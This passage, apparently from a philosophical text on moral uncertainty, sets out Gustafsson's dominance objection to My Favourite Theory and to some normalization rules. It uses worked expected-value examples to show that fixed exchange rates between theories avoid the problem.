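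My Favourite Theory always recommends the risky option. The person can work out the expected value of this plan before reading the argument. If the first theory is true, there is a 60 percent chance that the argument will support it, so the plan's expected value on that theory is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. It is the same on the second theory. Always choosing the safe option is worth 4 on both, so the person is following a plan that is worse according to every theory they take seriously. This objection doesn't compare values between theories, so a defender of My Favourite Theory can't dismiss it by denying that such comparisons make sense.

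Gustafsson extends the objection to the Borda rule and variance normalization. Narrow variance normalization fails in this case because, when there are only two options, it always picks the one preferred by the theory with more credence.

An exchange rate that stays fixed avoids the problem, even if the rate is arbitrary. If the first theory counts ten times as much as the second, the person takes the risk only when the argument supports the first theory. That plan is worth 4.6 on the first theory and 2.8 on the second, which favours the first heavily but is not worse than the safe plan on both. A person who keeps to one rate maximizes a single weighted sum of the theories' expected values, and a plan that is worse than another on every theory can't have the highest sum. Broad variance normalization with a fixed measure and comparison through shared content also avoid the problem. Armstrong's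 method may not, because its scales change whenever the person's credences do.
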